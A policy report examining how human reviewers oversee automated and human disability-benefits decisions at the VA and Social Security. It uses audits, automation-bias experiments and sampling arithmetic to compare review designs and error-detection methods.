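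### The Philadelphia authorizer

In July 2024 the VA's inspector general received a complaint that a senior claims processor in Philadelphia was "blindly" approving hundreds of decisions a day. A VA OIG review from September 2025 confirmed the complaint. The processor was checking colleagues' decisions, but the task is much the same as approving a computer's. In both cases the reviewer compares a finished decision with the file, then signs it or sends it back.

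From fiscal 2022 to 2024, the authorizer approved about 85,300 claims, roughly 19 times the average for the job. The authorizer spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, compared with about 21 minutes for other senior claims processors.

| Fiscal year | Claims authorized | Minutes per claim | National average, minutes | Authorizer's output as a share of the office's goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
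| 2022 | 17,448 | 6.3 | 21.7 | 37 percent |
| 2023 | 39,638 | 3.6 | 20.9 | 56 percent |
| 2024 | 28,225 | 4.2 | 20.8 | 36 percent |

Even at 3.6 minutes a claim, the 2023 claims would have taken about 2,380 hours, more than a standard work year of 2,080. At the national pace, they would have taken nearly seven people a full work year.

The authorizer has to confirm facts recorded in the application, the military separation papers and any form appointing a representative. Between January and June 2024, the authorizer approved about 15,600 decisions and opened about 17,700 documents, including 28 applications, six separation documents and four representative forms. About 91 percent of the documents were narratives of rating decisions, which the authorizer was supposed to check against the other records. The authorizer opened no documents for about 300 decisions.

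The auditors randomly sampled 32 of these decisions and found at least one error in 27. They estimated that about 13,200 of the 15,600 decisions (84 percent) contained an error. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be from 68 to 93 percent.

More than half of the sampled decisions had procedural errors, such as a wrong marker in the VA's system, but other errors mattered more. In one case, a lawyer who had no valid appointment signed the application, so the VA should not have processed it. The VA overpaid the veteran by about $14,300. Checking the application against the representative forms would have exposed the error. Another veteran claimed sleep apnoea, but no rating decision addressed it. Opening the application would have exposed the omission. The auditors estimated at least $2.2 million in improper payments over the six months.

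The review compares the authorizer's speed, but not error rate, with that of colleagues. People who spend 21 minutes on a claim presumably miss some errors too, so the 84 percent figure can't show how many errors a proper sign-off would have caught.

In October 2023 the district director wrote to the head of the Philadelphia office that it was "not physically possible" to authorize that many claims and do the job properly. The office head replied that the authorizer mostly handled easy claims, with one to three conditions, which a supervisor had screened first. But only 55 percent of the authorizer's claims in early 2024 involved three or fewer conditions, and the supervisor told the auditors that not every claim was screened. Colleagues who received screened claims often checked them again because they would be held responsible for any error.

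The office then limited the authorizer to eight to ten claims an hour, or 6 to 7.5 minutes each. The authorizer did not always keep to the limit, averaging 4.2 minutes per claim in fiscal 2024, which began that month. The limit also did not make the authorizer open the right documents.

Output targets probably explain much of this tolerance. In fiscal 2024 the office completed 67,151 claims that counted towards its goal, just above the roughly 66,900 needed for an "outstanding" rating on that measure. The authorizer accounted for 22,530 of them. If no one had done that work, the office would have missed even the lowest passing target in all three years. When the office head raised the risk in March 2024, the manager of the claims section replied that necessity outweighed it.

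Senior VA officials ordered two analyses later in 2024. Both identified a risk, but neither made recommendations or looked at which documents the authorizer had opened. The authorizer scored about 96.9 percent in the VA's routine quality reviews, which covered less than 1 percent of the authorizer's work. The VA agreed to correct the errors and set a January 2026 deadline for reviewing its controls on unusually fast authorizers.

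### Experiments on following a computer's advice

The Philadelphia case shows that a person can sign without checking, but not whether people check software less carefully than they check colleagues. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in the Netherlands. Participants made a simulated public-sector decision with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In three studies, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The third study used civil servants.

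In the second study, participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whatever the source of the advice. The civil servants did not. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in Dutch childcare benefits had made the civil servants more alert.

These results fit the Philadelphia case, since a tired or hurried reviewer may approve a colleague's work with as little scrutiny as a computer's. They do not show that people resist bad advice, which can be tested only by giving them bad advice in an experiment.

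In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half of the doctors received sound advice, and for the others the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9 percent on average and the others 73.3 percent, so the training evidently did not protect them fully. Because no group worked without a chatbot, the experiment doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

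Experience helps people somewhat when an automated suggestion is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, which was wrong on 12 of the 40 main scans. The least experienced group graded about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 46 percent for the most experienced group. Even the most experienced did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, though those scans may also have been harder.

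Staff at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when a technical fault caused their software to show some wrong risk scores. They used the scores to help decide which reports to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. One likely reason is that they could check the score against what they had heard from the caller and the family's records.

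A specialist who sees only a VA summary sheet has only the evidence that the software selected. None of these experiments tested disability claims staff, but together they suggest that reviewers catch more errors when they have formed a view from other evidence.

Better software could also make reviewers less watchful. At 21 minutes a claim, an authorizer gets through about 23 claims a day. If 10 percent are wrong, two or three a day need correcting. If 2 percent are wrong, an error comes up about once every two days, and the authorizer may get out of the habit of looking for errors. The National Academy of Social Insurance warned that automation bias may not appear in early trials, when staff are testing a tool, but may grow later.

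### Five ways to use a reviewer

An agency has to decide which cases a person reviews and what that person sees first. In a made-up example, software proposes decisions on 1,000 claims, denying 400 of them. It wrongly denies 60 claims and wrongly grants 40. A careful reviewer spends 20 minutes on each claim and catches 60 percent of the errors in the claims they review, while a hurried one spends 5 minutes and catches 15 percent. If the system makes reviewers open the source documents, they take 30 minutes and catch 80 percent.

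The software also flags 200 claims as doubtful, including half of its errors of each kind. To provide a second, independent decision, an employee spends an hour on each claim without seeing the software's answer. The employee also gets 100 claims wrong, but only 15 of these errors match the software's. A colleague then spends 20 minutes on each of the 170 disagreements and settles them correctly.

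| Design | Staff hours | Errors caught | Wrongful denials left | Wrongful grants left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every case, hurried | 83 | 15 | 51 | 34 |
| Every case, careful | 333 | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| Denials only, careful | 133 | 36 | 24 | 40 |
| Flagged cases only, careful | 67 | 30 | 42 | 28 |
| Every case, with forced reading | 500 | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Two independent decisions | 1,057 | 85 | 9 | 6 |

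Careful review of the flagged cases catches twice as many errors as hurried review of everything, in less time. An agency could measure its own catch rates by adding a few claims with known errors to reviewers' ordinary work. Without those rates, it can't tell which row of the table applies to it.

**Review of every case** makes one named person answerable for each decision and doesn't rely on software to pick out the doubtful ones. It is also the design that most easily becomes a formality. If an agency takes on more claims without adding staff, reviewers have less time for each claim but still sign every decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies can make flawed tools look legitimate. He recommends that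 agencies show that the oversight works before they adopt a tool.

**Review of denials only** puts staff time where a mistake harms the claimant most. The VA's survivors' software already works roughly this way, since it can grant some claims and passes the rest to staff. The design suits a benefit with a yes-or-no answer but works less well for veterans' ratings, where the software could grant 30 percent to someone who should get 50. To catch such errors, the agency would have to review every grant below the top rating, which is most of them. Wrongful grants also go unchecked and can later leave claimants in debt.

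**Review of flagged cases** is the cheapest design, but it depends on the software flagging doubtful cases. The VA's burial software failed to pass on many claims for transport costs, and its survivors' software apparently treated pulmonary hypertension as ordinary high blood pressure. Errors like these are the hardest to flag because the program detects nothing wrong. An agency using this design would need another check on the unflagged cases.

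**Two independent decisions** keep a reviewer from leaning on the first answer. The AI Act has a similar rule for some uses of biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Because this would roughly double the work in benefits decisions, it is more practical for a small group of high-stakes cases, such as ending someone's payments. The VA's second signature on higher levels of special monthly compensation is not independent, because the second person sees the first person's decision.

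A cheaper version asks the reviewer to commit to an answer before the software shows its own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two related methods on 199 people. With all three, people were less likely to accept wrong advice than when they were simply shown the software's explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an agency should expect complaints from staff.

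**Forced reading of source documents** would have addressed the Philadelphia problem most directly. The VA's system already recorded which documents the authorizer opened, so it could have kept the approval button locked until the authorizer had opened the application. But staff under pressure soon learn to open documents without reading them. Asking the authorizer to enter a detail found only in the document, such as the date the VA received the application or the number of conditions claimed, would be harder to get around. For summary sheets, the system could prompt the specialist to open records from the sources that the software could not search.

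### Time, targets and the right to disagree

A minimum time per case is easy to enforce, but a reviewer can meet it by leaving a file open on the screen. The 21-minute average isn't a good standard for review time either, since a claim for one condition needs less time than a claim for 50. Review times are more useful for deciding whose work to check. A manager who saw that someone averaged 3.6 minutes, compared with the 21-minute average, had good reason to look at what that person was opening, and the VA had the data to do this in 2023.

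Reviewers also need the power to change the result, which Arkansas nurses and Robodebt staff lacked. That power may not be enough if overriding the result takes more work than accepting it, as it does for VA staff who change a calculated percentage.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people are less likely to reject a wrong AI suggestion when doing so takes more work. In its experiment, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task, and those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than age or other personal characteristics did. An agency that wants reviewers to disagree when they should could let them send a claim back with one click and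 leave the correction to someone else.

Under its AI strategy, the VA expects to deliver benefits in "minutes not months", Nextgov reported. An authorizer's 21 minutes would fit within that. The danger is that managers will count on the software to cut staff, leaving each remaining reviewer with more claims. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits*, Jack Smalligan, who helped lead the task force's research, said that until SSA has put the principles and guardrails into practice, it should not cut staff on the assumption that AI can fill the gap.

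Targets that count only completed claims discourage reviewers from returning claims for correction, because a returned claim doesn't count. The VA could credit reviewers with completed work for justified returns, and exclude the output of unusually fast authorizers from an office's total until someone has checked it. Staff might then return sound claims to meet their targets, so a supervisor would also have to check some of the returns.

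## Finding errors through samples, audits and appeals

Even careful reviewers sign some wrong decisions, so agencies also check a sample of finished claims. In the VA's national programme, Systematic Technical Accuracy Review (STAR), analysts check randomly chosen claims to estimate accuracy nationally and for each regional office. Quality teams at the 57 regional offices check the work of individual employees, according to *Statement of Stephen Bracci* (2024), testimony to Congress on behalf of the VA's inspector general. The War Horse reported that a specialist on one of these teams reviews three to five random claims a month from each rating specialist, and that a colleague audits some of those reviews.

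### Accuracy by issue and by claim

The VA publishes its accuracy per medical issue and per whole claim. The target for issue accuracy is 98 percent, and the VA has missed its accuracy target for more than a decade.

| Date | Issue accuracy | Claim accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2017 | 96.0 percent | 91.6 percent |
| Low points, 2024 to early 2025 | About 90 percent | About 79 percent |
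| September 2025 | 94.1 percent | 83.6 percent |
| Spring 2026 | About 94 percent | About 84 percent |
| Summer 2026 | Above 94 percent | About 83 percent |

Accuracy has changed little since September 2025, although the VA now decides claims much faster. The September 2025 figures come from VBA's *Detailed Claims Data*, and the 2017 figures come from an earlier VBA release. The American Legion reported the latest issue accuracy rate in June 2026, and NOTUS reported the latest claim accuracy rate in August.

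Margarita Devlin, the senior benefits official, told Congress in April that AI-assisted tools had raised twelve-month issue accuracy to 93.95 percent, according to GovCIO Media. The twelve-month rate was higher, at 96.04 percent, in January 2017, nearly five years before the VA first tried its summary sheets.

Claim accuracy has fallen much further than issue accuracy since 2017, partly because claims seem to contain more issues. The 2017 twelve-month rates were 96.04 percent for issues and 91.02 percent for claims, which would imply about 2.3 issues per claim if mistakes fell at random. The September 2025 rates, 93.06 and 81.11 percent, would imply about 2.9. Mistakes cluster, so real claims often contain more issues than these estimates. By this rough method, about two-thirds of the ten-point fall in claim accuracy came from more mistakes per issue and a third from more issues per claim.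 Even if issue accuracy met the 98 percent target, about 6 percent of claims would contain an error.

If the 83 percent accuracy rate holds for all 3.11 million claims the VA finished in fiscal 2026, about 530,000 of them had at least one error. Many of those errors will not have changed the payment.

The VA designs its sample of files for a margin of error of 5 percentage points over twelve months. At 83 percent accuracy, about 220 files are enough for that margin. If the margin applies to the national rate, a rise from 79 to 83 percent could be due to chance. If it applies to each of the 57 offices, pooling their samples would cut the national margin to less than one point, and the rise would be too large to attribute to chance.

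### Error rates when people decide

An error rate for software means little without the rate for people doing the same work. The best recent evidence on human error rates comes from the inspector general's audits of specific types of decisions.

In October 2026 the inspector general published an audit of ratings for painful scars, which claims processors decide using the ordinary rating software. The auditors sampled 130 decisions from June 2024 to May 2025 and estimated that about 38 percent of all such decisions, or 17,900, contained an error, according to Bureaucracy Times' *VA Watchdog Finds $5.6 Million in Disability Overpayments* (2026). In about 7,400 of them, the processor lacked the physical finding, such as tenderness during an examination, that the VA requires to support a veteran's report of pain. The examination form did not clearly separate physical findings from reported pain.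 In about 5,500, the processor wrongly used several diagnostic codes for painful scars. The software had no adequate warning against this until April 2026.

The VA's press secretary objected that the auditors had based their estimates on 130 decisions, only seven of which involved an overpayment. This is a weak objection to the error rate, because a random sample of 130 is enough to estimate it at roughly 30 to 46 percent, and the VA uses random samples to estimate its own accuracy. The objection is stronger for the $5.6 million in overpayments, which depends on the seven cases, though the auditors had already reported a lower limit rather than their best estimate.

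Two months earlier, VA OIG's *Review of Assignment of Noncompensable Musculoskeletal Joint Disabilities* had examined joint conditions that the VA rated at 0 percent, which brings no payment. The review estimated that claims processors misapplied the rule on painful movement in 32,000 of 64,000 decisions, according to CCK Law's *Painful Motion VA Ratings*. About 12,000 of those errors cost veterans at least $45 million in total, an average of at least $3,750 each.

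The scar audit found overpayments and no underpayments, while the joint audit found underpayments. The choice of claims largely explains the difference. The scar sample was 70 grants and 60 increases, so it left out veterans whom the VA had refused, and a veteran rated at 0 percent can hardly be overpaid for that condition. Reading only one of these audits could lead someone to conclude that the VA is too generous or too strict.

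Bracci described two other audits of human decisions. One estimated that 38 percent of claims for hip and knee replacements led to a wrong payment after the VA changed the rating rules in 2021. The other found processing errors in about 75 percent of claims from veterans who said their disabilities kept them from working, American Legion reported. Its auditors sampled 80 denials as well as 120 grants, and estimated $84.7 million in underpayments and at least $9.8 million in overpayments.

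| Decisions | Who decided | Decisions with any fault | Decisions with a wrong payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High blood pressure, 2021–22 | Person with a summary sheet | At least 27 percent | Not reported |
| Survivors' benefits, 2023–24 | Software alone | Nearly all | About 5 percent |
| Painful scars, 2024–25 | Person | 38 percent | 7 of 130 sampled |
| Joints rated 0, 2024–25 | Person | 50 percent | About 19 percent |
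| Hip and knee replacements | Person | Not reported | 38 percent |
| Unable to work, 2022–23 | Person | About 75 percent | Not reported |

The software that grants survivors' benefits made payment errors about as often as the people who rated scars, although the software handled simpler claims. The auditors found wrong payments in 9 of 160 survivors' decisions (5.6 percent) and 7 of 130 scar decisions (5.4 percent), and the lower limit for both rates is about 2 percent. The software's letters were far worse than its payment decisions, but the auditors did not report on the letters in the scar cases.

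The 27 percent error rate for high blood pressure counts only wrong decisions. It is lower than most of the human rates in the table but still poor for a condition whose rating depends on simple measurements.

These audits overstate the VA's overall error rate because auditors choose subjects where they expect errors. VA OIG's *Accuracy of Claims Decisions Involving Conditions of the Spine* (2019) estimated that staff had wrongly processed more than half of 62,500 claims in early 2018. The office began the audit after deciding that spine claims carried a higher risk of error.

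People also had high error rates in difficult areas long before the current software existed. VA OIG (2013) found errors in 31 percent of 1,077 brain injury claims and then in 29 percent of 411. A fair baseline for the software would be the error rate of people deciding the same kind of claim, with the same reviewers judging both. The VA does not appear to have published one.

### How many files it takes to find a fault

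If a fault affects a share p of an employee's claims and a reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance that at least one of the checked claims has the fault is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives that chance for three reviews in a month, five reviews in a month, and three reviews a month for a year.

| Share of claims with the fault | 3 files | 5 files | 36 files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent | 30 percent |
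| 5 percent | 14 percent | 23 percent | 84 percent |
| 27 percent | 61 percent | 79 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 84 percent | 99.6 percent | 99.99 percent | Over 99.99 percent |

In any given month, a review of three files will usually miss an error that affects 5 percent of claims, though a year of such reviews will probably catch it. An error in 84 percent of claims should turn up almost immediately. The Philadelphia authorizer had an estimated error rate of 84 percent, yet scored about 96.9 percent in routine reviews. A random sample of 36 of the authorizer's files should have included about 30 with errors.

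So the sample size can't explain the score. The formula holds only if a reviewer who opens a faulty file always recognises and records the fault. If the chance of that is c, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ. A reviewer who catches the fault only half the time would still have an 80 percent chance of finding it within three files if it affects 84 percent of files. But if the checklist has no question about the fault, c is close to zero and reading more files hardly helps.

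Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits for the VA's inspector general, told NOTUS that the VA looks for errors with a limited checklist, while her auditors look for any decision that departs from policy or federal law. "We find a higher error rate," she said. The VA's checks on summary sheets and survivors' letters were similarly limited, mainly testing whether the software had followed its instructions.

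Reviewers also miss things that are on the checklist. Bracci cited a 2020 audit which found that regional quality specialists missed errors in about 35 percent of their reviews, and colleagues who rechecked their work did not reliably notice the missed errors. When employees contested an error, managers wrongly sided with them about half the time. Staff corrected about 45 percent of the errors late and never corrected 18 percent. The inspector general has since closed all its recommendations from that audit, so practice may have improved. Disabled American Veterans, a veterans' organisation, has asked the inspector general to examine how the VA produces its published error rates.

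Everyone who handles these reviews has some reason to prefer a result with no errors, because the employee's performance record and the accuracy rate the office reports both depend on it. Derek Debus, the veterans' lawyer, compared the system to "police officers investigating themselves".

### Sampling when a rule is wrong

A person who misreads one file usually reads the next one correctly, but a faulty rule in an automated system gives the same wrong result in every claim that meets its conditions. Reviewing one of those claims is enough to expose the error, and reviewing a hundred more decided by the same rules adds nothing.

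A random sample can easily miss errors in rules that rarely apply. If a rule applies to one claim in 5,000 and is always wrong, a random sample of 220 claims has about a 4 percent chance of including an affected claim. Testers can instead make up a claim for each path through the rules, however rare, and work out the right answer by hand. The VA's auditors did this with the calculator for special monthly compensation. The agency would have to rerun the tests whenever the law or the code changes.

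Software that reads documents needs random samples too, because its mistakes depend on handwriting, smudges and odd wording that testers would not think to invent. The sample should come from claims the tool handled. If a tool handles 1 percent of all claims and makes a mistake in a tenth of them, one claim in 1,000 across the agency contains such a mistake. Reviewers would need to read about 3,000 files from the whole agency for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, but only 29 from the claims the tool handled.

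Rules also make errors easier to correct. Once an agency understands a faulty rule, it can search for every claim that met the rule's conditions and correct them together, as the VA did with about 4,000 burial claims. When an employee makes a mistake, the agency learns little about which other files are wrong, except perhaps among those the same employee handled.

People can repeat an error too, if they all work from the same bad instructions. The auditors asked leaders of three VA policy offices how to apply the rule on painful joints and got three different answers, according to CCK Law. The VA does not expect to finish revising its manual until January 2027. A disputed rule like this leads to a mix of right and wrong decisions that looks like individual carelessness. Quality reviewers will often miss the problem because they learned the rule from the same manual.

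### A randomised test of quality review

For well over a decade, the Board of Veterans' Appeals sent a random 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions to a team of full-time attorneys for review. If an attorney found a legal error, the team wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that the courts sent back. Because the Board chose the drafts at random, the programme also amounted to an experiment on whether quality review works.

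Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, analysed the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Drafts were selected for review at random, so any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been due to the review. The researchers found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board. With so many cases, the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large benefit.

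From the Board's internal records, the researchers concluded that the programme probably failed because of its design. The Board used the same reviews to calculate the accuracy rate it reported, so every error the team recorded lowered that rate. Achieving a high rate therefore conflicted with finding and correcting errors. The small share of drafts reviewed does not explain the failure, because the researchers compared individual drafts that went through review with drafts that did not.

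The study covers lawyers reviewing legal reasoning, so it may not apply fully to claims processors checking dates and percentages. But the VA's regional offices had a similar conflict in 2020, when managers wrongly overturned half of the contested errors. An agency could reduce the conflict by having one group of reviewers find and correct errors, and having people outside the office check a separate sample to measure accuracy.

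The Board's method is also easy to copy. The VA already picks claims at random for review, so it could compare how often veterans later win a higher-level review or an appeal in reviewed and unreviewed claims. To test whether reviews prevent errors, the VA would need to have some decisions reviewed before it sends the decision letters.

### Social Security's federal reviews

Federal staff check some of the decisions that state examiners make on Social Security claims. Federal law requires SSA to review at least half of the states' approvals of SSDI claims, and of adult SSI claims, before payment begins. SSA uses a predictive model to pick the approvals most likely to be wrong. Separately, it draws random samples of approvals and denials from each state to estimate accuracy.

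The law therefore directs much closer scrutiny at wrongful grants than at wrongful denials. Stopping a wrongful grant saves the government years of payments, and doing so before payments start is far easier than recovering the money later. But a federal reviewer is much less likely to ever open the file of a wrongly denied claimant.

SSA changed its instructions for these reviews twice in autumn 2026, Newsroom America reported. In September it allowed federal reviewers to complete their own medical assessments when a file has certain gaps in its documentation. That could save weeks if reviewers would otherwise return the file to the state. But state examiners could hear less about what they left out, depending on what feedback SSA still sends.

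In November SSA revised its instructions on "probability of reversal", the likelihood that correcting a fault would change the decision. The threshold SSA sets affects the accuracy rate. If reviewers record a missing test only when the test would probably have reversed the decision, they will record fewer errors than if a modest chance is enough, even though the examiners' work is the same. The rates from before and after these changes may not be comparable, and anyone using them to judge IMAGEN or another new tool would need to know how many errors the new instructions add or remove.

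Federal reviewers work mainly from the file the state assembled, which helps explain why appeals reverse so many decisions to end benefits despite high accuracy scores.

### What each method catches, and how late

The errors in these programmes came to light in very different ways.

| Method | Example of what it found | Time from the start of the problem | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
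| Agency's own staff | Thin lists of evidence in automated survivors' decisions | Months | Faults that the checklist leaves out; evidence missing from the file |
| Hired contractor | Faults in all 37 high blood pressure sheets it checked | About a year | Questions the agency did not ask |
| Inspector general | Philadelphia authorizer | Nearly three years to the complaint, four to the report | Subjects nobody has complained about or chosen |
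| Court | Idaho's budget formula | More than four years | Programmes whose users cannot find a lawyer |
| Individual appeal | Half of SSA's fiscal 2016 decisions to end disabled workers' benefits | Months to years | People who don't appeal; the common cause of similar errors |

The VA's own staff found errors the fastest, but this helped little when managers dismissed their findings. The VA closed the 2020 report about survivors' decisions within a month, and the audit did not appear for another six years.

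Contractors can bring skills that an agency lacks, but the agency sets their questions and decides how much to publish. SSA released only a summary of Abt's bias study, which omitted the size of the gaps. Contractors' own work also needs checking. Elizabeth Curda of the GAO told the Senate in October 2025 that contractors carried out 93 percent of the VA's disability examinations in fiscal 2024, at a cost of more than $5 billion. The GAO had found breakdowns in how the VA identifies and corrects the most frequent or complex problems with those examinations. A poor examination can lead to the wrong rating even when the rating specialist handles it correctly or the summary sheet reports it accurately.

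Inspectors general have the widest powers to open files, and they judge decisions against the law as well as the agency's checklist. But they often depend on complaints, which prompted both the Philadelphia investigation and the review of the compensation calculator. They also have limited staff. SSA's inspector general issued 14 audit reports in the six months to March 2026, none of them on information technology, according to SSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The number of recommendations that SSA had not carried out fell from 265 to 137 over the past year, so the agency seems to be acting on them.

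Audits are slow even when they begin promptly. The joint audit appeared 16 months after the period it covered, and the scar audit nearly 17. The inspector general confirmed that similar joint errors were still occurring in November 2025. If staff had kept making errors at the same rate since the end of March, they would have made another 21,000 wrong decisions by November. The VA said in March 2026 that it had corrected all the errors the auditors identified, presumably meaning those in their sample rather than all 32,000.

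Delay also costs money. An August 2026 audit examined cases in which the VA had proposed to cut or end a veteran's benefits. The VA must by law first notify the veteran and allow 60 days to submit evidence, but VA OIG (2026) found that claims processors did not always do so. The audit estimated errors in about 34 percent of the cases, according to California American Legion's *One Third of Veteran Disability Reduction Cases Had Errors*. In many of them, the VA proposed a change, never finished the process and kept paying. The auditors thought this could cost another $964,000 a month until staff fixed the cases. They had shown officials the errors in August and September 2025, so a year's delay could cost more than $11 million. The VA may have to bear much of that, because federal law generally protects veterans from retroactive debts when the VA alone caused the mistake.

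Courts can force an agency to disclose information it wants to keep secret, as Idaho's case shows, and can end the use of a faulty method for everyone, but they hear very few cases. The US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims received more than 10,000 appeals in fiscal 2025, a record, and 9,600 of them contained errors, according to NOTUS. Errors were far more common than the VA's own accuracy rate suggests, but these disputes remained unresolved after every earlier stage, and lawyers rarely take hopeless cases. The court's figures are therefore better evidence about the Board's reasoning in hard cases than about ordinary claims.

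Debus would judge the VA by how many appeals succeed or are sent back for more work. Appeals are a good measure because the person deciding them has no stake in the original office's score and the claimant can add information missing from the file. But only some claimants appeal, and a successful appeal normally corrects one claim without showing whether the same error affected others.

Appeals may also be getting worse at finding errors. A Board attorney told NOTUS that colleagues under the new quotas send a case back as soon as they find one mistake, and leave any others for someone else. A veteran whose file has three mistakes may now need three rounds of appeal to correct them. In a survey commissioned by the staff union, 93 percent of the Board's attorneys said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review, though the union opposes the quotas, so the survey is partisan evidence.

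### Denials that nobody appeals

Most of these methods work poorly when the VA wrongly denies a claim for lack of a record and the veteran gives up. More veterans are at risk of this as the denial rate rises. It went from 35 percent in fiscal 2024 to 38 percent in fiscal 2025 and 39 percent in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to internal VA data that NOTUS obtained. In that quarter the VA finished nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same quarter two years earlier but granted 9,000 fewer. The increase does not prove that staff are denying good claims, since the easiest toxic exposure claims may have come in first.

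The VA could measure wrongful denials by taking a random sample of all denials and reworking each claim from the start. Staff would telephone the veteran, ask about doctors and hospitals that the form left out, request the missing records and order an examination where the law calls for one. A rating specialist who had not seen the first decision would then decide the claim. This is much more expensive than reading a file, but the sample can be small. If 10 percent of all denials were wrongful, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate between about 7 and 13 percent. Each percentage point would represent roughly 12,000 of the year's 1.2 million or so denials.

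The VA could also record which of the sampled claims had passed through Automated Decision Support. If the new search found a record the tool had missed, reviewers could trace the omission to a type of document or a system the software cannot read. They would also learn how often people working without the tool miss records.
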